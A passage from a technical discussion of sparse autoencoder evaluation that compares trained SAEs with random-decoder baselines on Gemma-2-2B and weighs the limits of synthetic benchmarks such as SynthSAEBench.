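How the SAEs are trained also matters. Matryoshka SAEs on this benchmark tend to have many latents that almost never fire, particularly at a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the problem by adding an extra loss term for each nested level, and Matryoshka did worse without it. The rarely firing latents might explain part of Matryoshka's last place at an L0 of 20, but they are a less convincing explanation at 100.

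For dictionaries much narrower than the set of true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking has better support, because it uses five seeds per setting and holds under most changes to the data. The same order may not hold for wider dictionaries or other training recipes.

### Random baselines on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues then used SAEs with a frozen random decoder or encoder to test how much of a normal SAEBench score depends on learning good directions. In a third version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

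| Score | Fully trained | Random decoder | Decoder near its random start | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each score. The random decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on RAVEL, while the version near its random start comes close on RAVEL but is far behind on probing. Across layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

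The third version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that starting direction. The "short" latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, yet that was enough to affect the model's answer. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the RAVEL score then fell only to 0.68.

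The random decoder is the more worrying result for anyone who scores single latents. Its directions have no learned meaning, yet its best latent identifies a concept almost as accurately as a trained SAE's best latent. A one-latent probing score of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has learned the concept, and a 0.03 difference between two designs is no larger than the difference between a trained decoder and a random one.

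Allowing five latents increased the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline in five of the six combinations of design and layer, for example from 0.03 to 0.05 in the table. Korznikov and colleagues read the still modest lead as evidence against the idea that SAEs represent concepts through groups of latents. The growth in the lead is, if anything, evidence for that idea, although it is about as large as the variation between seeds. The researchers did not run the absorption test on these baselines, so it is unknown whether a random decoder would also score well on it.

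### Linear by construction

In all of these synthetic experiments, every feature is a single fixed direction and an input is a weighted sum of such directions. SAEs assume exactly this structure, so the experiments are a fair minimum test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. But the experiments don't show whether a design will work on features with another shape, such as the months of the year, which Mistral-7B represents as a ring.

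The synthetic trees are also tidier than language, because a child feature never appears without its parent and has only one parent. By contrast, the absorbing latents that Zhang and colleagues found in the spelling data only partly overlapped with the main latent's concept. SynthSAEBench may therefore overrepresent the absorption that a strict hierarchy causes and leave out the kind that arises when two concepts only overlap. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are informed guesses.

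Gains on synthetic data may not carry over to language models, as the improved SAE from *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* shows. One of its main changes was an encoder that uses the remaining error to correct its first estimate of the latents' activations. This raised F1 on synthetic data, although more than three rounds of correction improved reconstruction but made recovery worse, much as in Matching Pursuit. On language models, the version that had worked best on synthetic data seemed to break, and a gentler version gave no improvement that the author could distinguish from noise. The author suspects that some of the gains came from overfitting to this one synthetic data set, and plans to test future designs on several data sets with different properties.
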